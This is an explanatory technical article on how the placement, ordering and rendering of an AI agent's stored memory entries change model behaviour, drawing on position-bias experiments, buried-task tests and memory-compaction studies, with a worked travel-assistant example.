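# How position, order and wording change the effect of an AI agent's stored memory

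## How an agent's stored memory reaches the model

An AI agent is a program that gives a large language model a task and lets it act through tools, such as a search engine, a code editor or a booking system. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so the model itself retains nothing between sessions. Developers who want an agent to remember a customer's diet, or a repair that failed last week, usually have it write notes to a file or a database. Software then pastes some of those notes into the model's input in a later session. The stored notes are the agent's memory store, and each item in it, whether a fact about the user, a rule or a worked example, is an entry.

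A model's context is everything it receives for one response: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the results that tools have returned, and any memory that the software has pasted in. The model processes all of this, including the memory, as one sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and it writes its response one token at a time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of ChatGPT recalling a user's name, which it does by looking the name up in its context, without changing its weights.

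A memory entry affects behaviour only as tokens among other tokens in the model's context, and the same entry can have very different surroundings. In long contexts, for instance, models have recalled material from the middle less reliably than material at either end, an effect that *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) cites as "lost in the middle". Reading an entry in the store doesn't show where it will appear in the model's context.

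### From a conversation to an action

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates the formation of memories, their later evolution and their retrieval, and adds that the system formats what it retrieves for the model to use. Because that last point covers a lot, this section uses five steps: writing, storage, retrieval, rendering and response. OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization*, a tutorial with code for a travel concierge, includes all five.

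At the writing step, a model turns part of a conversation into an entry. The concierge has a tool for saving notes, with instructions to keep each note to one or two sentences and phrase it as a lasting statement. In the sample run, the user asks the agent to remember that he is vegetarian, and the saved note is "Vegetarian (prefers vegetarian meal options when traveling)." The note partly recasts a fact about what he eats as a preference.

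One model may write a memory entry and a different model may later act on it. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, call these models the writer and the reader. When they kept the reader fixed and swapped the writer, accuracy on questions about the recorded history changed by 9.91 percentage points for one pairing and by 13.28 points in the opposite direction for the reverse pairing. They used two small open-weight models and 48 synthetic histories, so the effect sizes may not hold for larger systems. Still, a person who inspects the store sees one writer's version of events, which may omit evidence that a later session needs.

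The concierge's store attaches a date and a few keywords to each note. At the end of a session, a second model merges the new notes into the long-term list, removes duplicates, keeps the newer of two conflicting notes and drops anything about a single trip. OpenAI calls this the most error-prone stage of the cycle.

Retrieval selects entries for the current session. The concierge takes the six long-term notes with the latest dates. Older notes stay in the store, where anyone can read them, but do not reach the model. Other systems select by similarity. They convert the request and the entries into lists of numbers and return the entries whose numbers are closest to the request's. At the start of every session, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code loads up to the first 200 lines or 25KB of the notes it writes for itself. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes an agent that opens memory files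 on demand, so an entry enters the context partway through the work.

Rendering is the step in which software turns the chosen entries into prompt text. The concierge's code sorts the notes from newest to oldest, puts a dash before each, and inserts the list into the system prompt between a user profile and a policy on how to use memory. It includes each note's text but not its date. Under the policy, the model should prefer the more recent note "by date" when two notes in the same list conflict, but nothing in the policy indicates that the list runs from newest to oldest. Unless a note's text includes a date, the order of the list is the model's only sign of the note's age. The merging step should already have removed most conflicts, but the model lacks the dates that would settle any that remain, although a person reading the store could see them.

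In the response step, the model produces a reply or a tool call, such as a flight search with a price filter, and the agent's software carries out any tool call. The results can become new memory entries, so Du describes the process as a loop in which one bad write can pollute the store for many later steps.

### Notation

Write m₁, …, mₙ for the entries that retrieval has chosen, and q for the current request together with the conversation around it. An order π is an arrangement of the numbers 1 to n, so that mπ(1) is the entry that comes first in the prompt and mπ(n) the one that comes last. A template φ is everything else the rendering step settles: the fixed text, the headings and separators, and the place in the context where the memory goes. The prompt is then

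x = φ(q, mπ(1), …, mπ(n)).

The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given x and the tokens it has already written. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole response y gives p(y | x), the model's distribution over responses. Agents usually sample from this distribution, so two runs on the same prompt can end differently. Any effect of order or layout has to be distinguished from this sampling noise.

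*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives a similar formula, in which the output is sampled from the model given the agent's observations joined to whatever a query retrieves from memory. The symbol ⊕ stands for the joining, which can be anything from concatenating texts to "structured fusion". In the notation here, π and φ specify what ⊕ leaves open. Four kinds of change can then occur while the store's content stays the same.

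| Term | Meaning | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Where an entry stands in the context, measured from the start or the end | φ and π together |
| Order | The sequence of the entries relative to one another | π |
| Wording | The words and grammar in which an entry states its content | each mᵢ |
| Format | Layout that leaves the words alone, such as bullets, headings or capital letters | φ |

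Someone who inspects the store sees the memories m₁, …, mₙ, while the model receives the prompt x. Software could close that gap by saving a copy of every x, but the inspector could still learn p(y | x), the probability of an output y given that prompt, only by running the model.

A model is permutation invariant for a given template and request if the order of the entries makes no difference at all. Formally, for any two orders π and σ and every response y,

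p(y | φ(q, mπ(1), …, mπ(n))) = p(y | φ(q, mσ(1), …, mσ(n))).

This condition is strict, and a weaker one is often enough in practice. An inspector usually cares about a class of responses, such as all those that book a flight above the user's limit, and the total probability of that class may hold steady while the phrasing of the replies varies. Invariance is also not always desirable. In OpenAI's concierge, the order of the notes indicates their age, and a model that ignored order would lose that information.

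### A travel assistant with three entries

Consider an invented travel assistant whose store holds three entries:

- m₁: Prefers aisle seats.
- m₂: Flights must cost no more than $400 per person.
- m₃: One member of the party uses a wheelchair.

The user asks for a flight to Denver on the first weekend in May. One rendering puts the memory before the request, as a list, in the order m₁, m₂, m₃:

```
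You are a travel assistant.

Known about this user:
- Prefers aisle seats.
- Flights must cost no more than $400 per person.
- One member of the party uses a wheelchair.

Request: Book us a flight to Denver for the first weekend in May.
```

Another puts it after the request, on one line, in the order m₃, m₂, m₁:

```
You are a travel assistant.

Request: Book us a flight to Denver for the first weekend in May.

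Notes: One member of the party uses a wheelchair. | Flights must cost no more than $400 per person. | Prefers aisle seats.
```

The wording of every entry is identical. Suppose the search returns two flights, one at $380 with a 35-minute connection between distant gates and a nonstop at $430. The assistant could book the cheaper flight, book the nonstop and exceed the limit, or ask. The entries contain both constraints but don't rank them, so a careful reader of the store can foresee the conflict but can't tell how the assistant will resolve it.

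Suppose further that the assistant asked before booking in 90 of 100 runs on the first prompt and 60 of 100 on the second. That gap would show that the rendering changed the assistant's behavior. If the counts were 90 and 88, sampling noise would be enough to explain the difference. Even the larger gap would not show whether position, order or format caused the change, because the two prompts differ in all three.

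Three memory entries can be arranged in six orders, and ten in 3,628,800. If a developer can also choose among five templates and three places in the prompt for the memory, the same ten entries can produce 54,432,000 different prompts. Testing each prompt once, at one per second, would take 630 days, and a single response to each would give little information about the distribution of possible responses. Two acceptable phrasings for each entry would multiply the number of prompts by another 1,024.

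These figures count prompts, most of which may lead to much the same behaviour. Whether they do has to be tested, and the results can differ between models and tasks. A working agent also encounters very few of these prompts, because code like the concierge's puts a given set of dated notes in exactly one order. That order changes whenever a note's date changes. For example, a note that the merging step rewrites and redates moves to the top of the list, even if its content is the same.

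### The claim that text memory is inspectable

A common argument for keeping an agent's memory in plain text is that people can read it, whereas they cannot read changed weights. Letta, a company that builds memory systems for agents, says developers can inspect what an agent has learned in text, check whether it is correct and debug failures directly, while weight updates are opaque and require systematic evaluations to detect problems. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes this opacity to knowledge being spread across billions of parameters instead of sitting in modules that someone could examine. Du says most deployed agents use "inspectable stores" partly because it is hard to say exactly where in the weights a user's birthday is. Hu and colleagues describe explicit memory units as typically transparent and easy to edit and interpret.

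These are mostly claims about the stored entries m₁, …, mₙ, and as such they hold up well. Anyone can check whether the user really has a $400 limit, and correct the entry if not. If retrieval brings up harmful information, a person can delete the document, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. Its text then drops out of every later prompt unless another entry repeats it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* promises developers full control over "what agents retain", which is also a claim about the contents of the store. Letta's contrast suggests a stronger claim, that text memory can do without the systematic evaluations that weight updates need. That would follow only if the content of the entries determined the agent's behaviour regardless of the order and template the software used.

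In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of posts on agents that keep learning after release, Subramani, Arike and colleagues also want memory in natural language that humans can edit, but they break interpretability into parts. Their post *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* lists four: whether the storage is readable, whether it is clear how the agent retrieves a memory, whether the memories can be detached from the main model, and whether the agent reasons in words about each memory it uses. Another post in the series, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, concedes that weight updates can also be interpretable, so the difference between them and text memory is one of degree. A plain-text store is readable, but an agent may still use it badly. Du reports that agents with external stores sometimes ignore the records they retrieve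 or use them inconsistently. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes memory files as context and "not enforced configuration", and advises users that Claude follows specific, concise instructions more consistently.

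## Where a memory sits in the context

Agents sometimes ignore the memory entries they retrieve, and one suspected reason is where those entries sit in the context. In 2023, several models answered questions much better when the relevant text was near the start or end of the context than when it was in the middle. Several newer models show little or none of this gap when they only have to look up a fact. But some of them still fail often when the text in the middle is a task to carry out and similar tasks surround it.

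### The 2023 experiments

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave each model a set of Wikipedia passages followed by a question. Exactly one passage contained the answer. They used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. A search system chose the other passages, the distractors, by picking the most relevant ones that didn't contain the answer, so they were often on the right subject. Each passage was at most 100 tokens long, and a prompt with 20 passages averaged about 2,900 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model.

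To test position, Liu and colleagues moved the answer passage to different places in the list and left the distractors in order of relevance. The right answer stayed the same throughout. They also had the models choose the most probable token at every step, which removes most sampling noise. With 20 passages, the models answered these percentages of the questions correctly, depending on where the answer passage stood:

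| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 16.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 4.5 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 4.2 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores form a lopsided U. The advantage of text near the start is called primacy, the advantage near the end is called recency, and the dip between them is called "lost in the middle". People show a similar pattern when they try to recall a list of words.

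Without any passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from what it had learned in training. It scored 88.3% when given only the passage containing the answer, but 53.8% when that passage was tenth of 20, slightly worse than with no passages. Claude-1.3, by contrast, scored 48.3% without passages and at least 55.9% with them, regardless of where the answer passage was placed.

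The U-shaped pattern in accuracy remained when Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. They did this because search results usually run from best to worst, so a model might have learned to favor the top of a list. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer came first and rose slightly when it came later. The pattern also remained when they replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, although every model's accuracy went up.

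Their other task needed no understanding of language. The model received 75, 140 or 300 pairs of long random identifiers and had to return the partner of a requested identifier. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length. With 300 pairs, a prompt of about 15,000 tokens, the long-input version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% when the requested pair was at the worst position in the list. It scored 100% when the researchers put the requested identifier before the list as well as after it. Most language models process each token using only the tokens before it, so a request that comes last can't influence how the model processes the list.

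However, repeating the question this way barely helped with the Wikipedia passages. This matters for agents because a memory in the system prompt also comes before the user's request. Stating the request twice might help the model find an exact match without helping it judge which of several similar notes is relevant.

Adding more text brought little benefit. In a test with ordinary search results, where the answer might appear in several passages or none, increasing the number of passages from 20 to 50 raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3.

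### Newer models on the same kind of test

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the passage test with eight newer models. The smallest, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, has 1.7 billion weights, and DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion. Each prompt held 20 documents, with the document containing the answer in 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th place. The researchers used 500 questions in each of four languages and asked each one at all five positions.

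They summarise a model's sensitivity to position as the largest difference between its scores. In slightly simplified notation, the score at position k is

eₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ M(f(xᵢₖ), yᵢ)

and the difference is

Δ = maxₖ eₖ − minₖ eₖ.

Here N is the number of questions, xᵢₖ is the prompt for question i with the answer document in position k, f(xᵢₖ) is the model's answer and yᵢ is the correct one. M is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Δ is a spread, the best score minus the worst across prompts with the same content. These are the spreads in percentage points, with the models answering directly and not reasoning at length first:

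| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-5.2's spread in English is about a tenth of GPT-3.5-Turbo's in 2023. The smallest model has the largest spread in every language, but otherwise size predicts spread poorly. In Arabic, for example, DeepSeek-V4 has a spread of 6.2 points, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B has a spread of 2.3.

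Even a model whose accuracy didn't depend on position would show some spread by chance, because a spread can't be negative. If a model answers 70% of 500 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points. Among five independent scores with the same true value, the highest exceeds the lowest by about 2.3 standard errors on average, or 4.8 points here. Seven of the eight English spreads are below that.

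The five scores weren't independent, though, because each model answered the same questions at every position. A hard question tends to be hard wherever its document is placed, so the scores tend to move together and chance produces smaller gaps between them. If the correlation between a model's results on the same question at two positions were 0.5, the expected spread from chance would be 4.8 × √(1 − 0.5), or 3.4 points. At a correlation of 0.8 it would be 2.1 points, the same as GPT-5.2's spread in English. GPT-5.2 may therefore have no position effect on this test, while Qwen3-1.7B's spread of 6.8 points is hard to explain by chance at either correlation.

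Li and colleagues found that most models did better with the answer document near either end of the context than in the middle. Chance alone could put the best and worst positions anywhere, so this pattern suggests that position has a small effect in several of the other models.

They also chose their distractors at random, which makes the right document easier to spot. Easier distractors can't be the whole reason for the improvement since 2023, because older models showed a U-shaped pattern with random passages too. Still, an agent's memory system usually retrieves entries because they resemble the request, so a relevant note tends to sit among others that look relevant. Small spreads among random documents are weaker evidence about agent memory.

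Li and colleagues then switched on thinking mode, in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This made the results of both DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 more even across positions. The researchers examined 65 questions where thinking had helped DeepSeek-V3.2. Without thinking, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of them, and had cited supporting documents but missed the most relevant one in 28%. The researchers found no clear explanation for the rest. They call thinking models "nearly immune" to position, which is a strong phrase for a document test on two models from one developer, both of which had small spreads in English even without thinking.

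Li and colleagues ran a larger test of reasoning, moving the correct answer among options A to D across more than 14,000 English multiple-choice questions. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the spread across positions fell from 12.1 points to 2.7 for Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. It stayed at 3.6 for GPT-5.2 and rose from 1.6 to 3.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2. With the same instruction in Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a spread of 20.8 points over 1,425 questions, far more than chance would produce. Reasoning usually reduced the effect of position, but a developer couldn't assume it would for a particular model and language.

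### Tasks in the middle of the context

Besides looking up facts in its context, an agent may also have to carry out an instruction it received thousands of tokens earlier. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, came closer to that situation by placing a school-level maths problem at the end or in the middle of a long prompt. They filled the rest of the prompt with other maths problems and their worked solutions, with maths problems without solutions, or with neutral text from Wikipedia and the news. The prompts were about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens long.

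They tested nine models, five older and four newer, on 50 problems per condition. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved at the longest length, first with the problem at the end and then with it in the middle. Only the older models have results for neutral text.

| Model | Worked solutions | Unanswered problems | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94 → 0 | 92 → 4 | 90 → 58 |
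| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 → 8 | 98 → 4 | 98 → 100 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 → 56 | 82 → 34 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 98 → 98 | 98 → 76 | 98 → 96 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98 → 92 | 96 → 60 | 98 → 96 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 → 68 | 84 → 30 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 → 98 | 100 → 50 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 → 96 | 100 → 82 | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 → 96 | 98 → 64 | – |

With 50 problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the small differences in the table mean little. Some larger ones are also unstable: when the researchers repeated the DeepSeek-V3.2 test among unanswered problems with a different random seed, the model's score in the middle was 90% instead of 76%. MiMo-v2-Flash's fall from 96% to 8% is too large for the margin of error to explain, and the model scored 12% in the middle with the other seed.

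The surrounding text had a large effect. MiMo-v2-Flash, made by Xiaomi, solved every problem placed in the middle of 64,000 tokens of neutral text, but almost none placed in the middle of other maths problems. Three of the four newer models did well when the problem was surrounded by worked solutions, but all four lost 18 to 54 points when it was surrounded by unanswered problems. Three of the four were in thinking mode, including MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which lost the most.

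The five older models could apparently do the arithmetic but often did it for the wrong problem. When the problem they were asked to solve was in the middle, 76% of their errors matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Some matches are coincidence, because school maths problems tend to have small whole numbers as answers. In one condition, all of Qwen 2.5-7B's wrong answers matched the answer to the last filler problem.

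Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the problem in prompts of 8,000 tokens, using filler on which each model had done badly. A second copy in the middle helped some models a lot and others hardly at all. Kimi k2.5 went from 40% to 92% and MiMo-v2-Flash from 22% to 70%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 68% to 72% and Qwen 2.5-7B stayed at 4%. A copy at the end brought all nine models within 4 points of their scores when the problem appeared only at the end.

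At 64,000 tokens, the end copy fully restored the performance of two of the four older models that the researchers tested with worked solutions. Qwen 2.5-7B remained 10 points short and GLM-4.7-FlashX 12 points short. The recovery shows that the models could still solve the problem, but it doesn't isolate position as the cause. The researchers point out that a copy at the end is not only more recent but also repeats the content and makes it more prominent.

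They also accept that interference from similar questions might explain much of what they call positional sensitivity. When dozens of unanswered problems surround the target, being last is a strong clue to which one the model should solve. On that account, a target in the middle lacks this clue, but text there isn't harder for the model to use in general. The results with neutral text support this for most of the older models. The exception is Qwen 2.5-7B, which lost about 30 points in the middle of neutral text at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, over two random seeds. For that small model, position and length seem to matter even without competing problems.

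A second set of questions, in multiple-choice science, gave weaker results in the same direction. At 8,000 tokens with worked solutions as filler, all nine models did worse in the middle, by 6 to 40 points. Only Qwen 2.5-7B's drop was statistically significant after correcting for nine comparisons.

### Very long and very short contexts

Many models accept well over 64,000 tokens. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested four models up to their full limits, which ranged from 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3.2 to a million for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They inserted a paragraph of invented facts into text from Honoré de Balzac's cycle of novels *La Comédie humaine*, varying the paragraph's depth and the text's length across ten values each. Because the facts were invented, the models couldn't answer from their training. Some questions asked for a stated fact and others for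 a conclusion that followed from the facts. GPT-5-mini, one of the four models tested, graded all the answers, and a human grader agreed with it on 59 of 60 sampled answers.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 recalled stated facts almost perfectly at every depth. GPT-5-mini dropped to about 80% when the paragraph was exactly halfway through the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst overall, with 79% on stated facts and 59% on inferences. Its inference score fell to nearly 50% in the middle, then recovered towards the end, forming the clearest U-shaped curve of the four models. Context length alone can't explain this ranking, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had over five times as much text as Claude Haiku 4.5.

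Another instruction in the prompt could change the effect of position. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili told the models to answer "Not mentioned" if the text didn't contain the information, and not to make anything up. At full length, this reduced GPT-5-mini's recall of stated facts from 89% to 72%. Once the text exceeded 60% of the model's limit, the failures clustered in its middle and later parts. An agent's system prompt may well contain a similar warning, written without memory in mind.

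Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through a full-length text in nine patterns. GPT-5-mini answered all ten factual questions correctly when most of the facts lay near the two ends, and none when they clustered tightly around the centre. The researchers calculate that chance would almost never produce such a difference, and they conclude that the weakness is structural. Their calculation treats the ten answers as independent, but the model gave all ten in response to a single prompt. If it misjudged the text as containing nothing relevant, that single error would account for all ten failures. In another pattern that also favoured the centre, the model answered six of the ten questions correctly.

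Not every long-context result is U-shaped. In *MGAL*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed single sentences from United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and had 12 models, including GPT-5, choose the missing sentence from a list. The models made the most errors when the gap came early in the text and fewer towards the end. This fits recency without primacy, which is how the researchers interpret it. However, they compared different gaps at different positions rather than moving the same gap, so the early sentences may have been harder to restore.

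At the other extreme, many agents load only a few memories. The travel concierge in OpenAI's tutorial shows the model six notes. The closest evidence for such short lists comes from *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Shamay, 2026), which tested prompts of ten workplace messages, or 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. Five of the ten messages were important. Shamay put these at the start, in the middle or at the end of the prompt, or scattered them, and the model rated the importance of every message from 0 to 3. The model earned 1 point for matching Shamay's own rating and half a point for being one step away.

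Across 11 model configurations, he detected no penalty for placing messages in the middle. Important messages scored 0.022 points higher at the end than at the start, but the difference was not significant after he corrected for multiple comparisons. The mix of messages had a larger effect. Scores on important messages were 0.077 points higher when the prompt included five unimportant messages than when it contained ten important ones.

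This is modest evidence of safety. Shamay notes that the test had little power to detect a small penalty, and he supplied all the messages and ratings himself. The task also required the model to rate every message, so it never had to find one message among many. A further trial with 30 messages, which he calls exploratory, gave some sign that a penalty for important messages in the middle begins to appear at that size.

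### Why the results differ

DeepSeek-V3.2 appears in four of these experiments, and its sensitivity to position varied between them. In the 20-document test by Li and colleagues, its English spread was 2.1 points, within the range of chance. It found the invented facts in the Balzac test at nearly every depth up to 128,000 tokens. In the maths test, in reasoning mode, it lost nothing among worked solutions but 22 points among unanswered problems. In Shamay's short prompts, it had the largest preference for the end of any model, at 0.125 points. The settings differed, but model size can hardly explain why the same model looks insensitive to position in one test and sensitive in another.

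Context length partly explains the loss. Among worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 12 points in the middle at 8,000 tokens, 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000. But a long context is neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 22 points in under 3,000 tokens in 2023, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost nothing in a million. Among unanswered problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 32 points at the shortest length, but only 16 and 18 at the longer ones.

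The kind of task may matter more. In a lookup test, the final question shares a name or subject with the passage that answers it, which gives the model something to search for. In the maths test, the problem is in the middle and is followed by more filler, so the model can find it only by recognising it as the one to solve. This is harder when the surrounding text is similar, whereas news articles can't be confused with a maths problem. Inference probably falls between lookup and a buried task. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20 points lower on inferences than on stated facts, although the same paragraph contained the evidence for both.

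*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared 59 models. Most had perfect scores on the standard test of finding one planted sentence in a long text, but those scores didn't reliably predict how well the models summarised documents or answered questions with citations. *HELMET*'s own question-answering tests put the answer passage at six evenly spaced positions among passages that a search system had found relevant, which is closer to what a memory system produces.

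Reasoning before answering lets a model compare similar items and notice which one fits, and most of the errors it corrected in DeepSeek-V3.2 were wrong choices between similar items. It didn't protect the newer models from the effect of unanswered maths problems. This may be because more reasoning helps a model choose between documents once it knows the question, but doesn't help if it starts on the wrong problem. No experiment here tests that idea, or varies length, filler, task and reasoning together on the same models.

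A developer can't fill the gap from published scores either. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 11 long-context benchmarks and found none that varied position, filler and length together for reasoning tasks. They also checked the main results tables for four major model releases in May 2026. All four included tests of coding and tool use, but none included any of the seven long-context benchmarks they were looking for.

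### One entry in a long session

The invented travel assistant from the previous section has a note in its memory store: "Flights must cost no more than $400 per person." Suppose its software puts the note 600 tokens into the system prompt, and the assistant then runs 30 searches that each return 2,000 tokens of flights and fares. When the assistant chooses a flight, the note is still 600 tokens from the start of the context but over 60,000 tokens from the end. It is in the first 1% of the text, where GPT-3.5-Turbo did best in 2023, rather than in the middle. The same would be true of a rule in CLAUDE.md, the instruction file that Claude Code loads when a session begins.

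With the same memory store, the assistant could instead open its memory file on demand, after the 15th search. The same note would then enter the context at around token 31,000 and be almost exactly halfway through it by the time of the booking.

How much the difference matters depends on what the assistant has to do with the note. If the user asks, "What's my limit for flights?", the question points to the answer, and a model that does well on lookup tests should find it in either place. During booking, the latest search result lists only fares and times, and the assistant has to apply the limit without being asked about it. That is more like the buried maths problem than a lookup, although a spending limit is a standing condition and not one of many similar tasks waiting for an answer. The maths test also compared only the middle with the end, so it doesn't show how well models would have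 handled a task at the very start.

When the models got a maths problem wrong, they had often answered a neighbouring one, and an assistant might likewise apply a neighbouring figure. The store could also contain "Hotels must cost no more than $250 per night" or "Flights for the March trip can cost up to $600." Either is a more plausible source of confusion than a note about aisle seats. The software could reduce the risk by repeating the flight limit just before the booking step. A copy at the end did this for the maths problems, though less completely at 64,000 tokens than at 8,000.

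A person who reads the store can find the hotel limit and the March exception and reword or delete them. But most of the competing figures in this session are fares and fees in 60,000 tokens of search results, which aren't in the store.

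## The order in which memories are stored and shown

The order of an agent's memories matters at two points. The first is when software works through past conversations and decides what to keep, merge or overwrite. A bad order here can permanently remove text from the store. The second is when the final entries are rendered for the model. Order at this point leaves the store intact and can change only how the model uses the entries.

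### Processing the same records forwards and backwards

In *RoutePrism*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an agent's memory twice from the same records, once in their original order and once in reverse. The records' text and dates, the memory software and the model that answered questions stayed the same, so any difference between the two memories came from the order of processing.

Most of the tests used PersonaMem, a set of simulated conversations between users and a language model. Each user has four to seven recorded sessions, and each question has four possible answers. The main memory program, a "compactor", groups records that share enough words and keeps only the record that arrived last in each group.

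One question was about a user's experience of making a budget. The compactor put all four of the user's records into one group and kept only the record it processed last. In forward order, that was the fourth record, which was about later financial activities. In reverse order, it was the first, in which the user describes the joy of making a budget plan with friends. Of these two records, only the first supports the right answer.

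To measure such changes, Xu and colleagues compared the records that reached the model. If V₁ is the set of records after forward processing and V₂ the set after reverse processing, their overlap is

J = |V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁ ∪ V₂|.

J is the number of records in both sets divided by the number in either. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing, as in the budgeting example. Over 63 questions from 29 users, the compactor's average J was 0.057. A simpler program that keeps the last three records to arrive averaged 0.166. For a user with six or more sessions, the last three and the first three can't overlap.

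Different records don't always lead to different answers, and some differences between answers are only sampling noise. The researchers therefore sampled several answers from each prompt and calculated

D = H₁₂ − H₀.

H₁₂ is how often an answer based on one memory differs from an answer based on the other. H₀ is how often two answers to the same prompt differ, averaged over the two prompts. Subtracting H₀ from H₁₂ removes the sampling noise.

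Suppose the invented travel assistant asks before booking 90% of the time with one prompt and 60% of the time with another. Two runs on different prompts disagree 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of the time. Two runs on the same prompt disagree 18% of the time for the first prompt and 48% for the second, or 33% on average. D is the difference, 0.42 − 0.33 = 0.09. If the rates were 90% and 88%, D would be only 0.0004. D reaches 1 only if each prompt always produces the same answer and the two answers differ.

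When GPT-5.6 Luna answered the questions, D was 0.529 for the compactor (95% interval 0.361 to 0.690) and 0.493 for the program that keeps three records (0.376 to 0.604). Both values are large, so processing order clearly changed the answers under both programs.

Reversing the order raised accuracy by 44 percentage points with the compactor but by only 3 points (interval −18 to +24) with the three-record program, although the answers changed about as much in both cases. With the three-record program, gains on some questions offset losses on others, so a developer who compared only the average scores would probably have concluded that order didn't matter.

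### Restoring the lost record

Xu and colleagues next tested whether the missing records had caused the wrong answers. They took questions for which one processing order had lost a single record that supported the right answer. They gave the model four versions of the prompt: with the supporting record present, absent, put back, or replaced by a different record from the same user. All four prompts had the same number of records and the same length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column comes from LongMemEval-S, a benchmark whose users have 38 to 62 sessions each.

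| Supporting record | Compactor (33 questions) | Last three records (36 questions) | Longer histories (24 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 | 94.0 | 100 |
| Absent | 21.0 | 26.9 | 0 |
| Restored | 88.1 | 91.7 | 100 |
| Replaced by another record | 28.0 | 16.7 | 4.2 |

Without the supporting record, Luna did about as well as guessing among four options, which would be right 25% of the time. Putting the record back restored nearly all of Luna's accuracy, while adding a different record of the same length did little or nothing, so the improvement came from the record's content rather than its length.

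Three other proprietary models gained at least as much from the restored record as Luna did with the compactor. The small Qwen3-8B gained 21 points, but the interval for that gain included zero.

These figures show how much harm losing a needed record does, but not how often one is lost. With the compactor, the two orders sent different records to the model for all 63 questions, but the supporting records differed for only 39. Answers differed between the two orders for 72% of those 39 questions and 28% of the other 24, before correcting for sampling noise.

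### Which record survives

The order of the records could affect which ones the compactor groups together or which one it keeps from each group. Xu and colleagues separated these effects by using a new order for one step and the original order for the other. The table shows the number of questions, out of 63, for which the model received a different set of records.

| What followed the new order | Full reversal | Second half first | Even-numbered sessions first |
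|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping and choice of record | 63 | 63 | 43 |
| Choice of record only | 63 | 63 | 41 |
| Grouping only | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The choice of record matters more because the compactor groups records very readily. A record joins a group if the words it shares with the group's representative make up at least 5.5% of the distinct words in the two combined. Across all possible orders, this produced an average of about 1.7 groups from a user's four to seven sessions. Most records end up together in any order, so the grouping can't vary much. Keeping one record per group then discards most of the history, and the order determines which part remains.

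With a stricter threshold of 10%, about 80% of possible orders still changed which records survived. The changes disappeared when the compactor used the original order for both grouping and choosing records, regardless of the order they arrived in.

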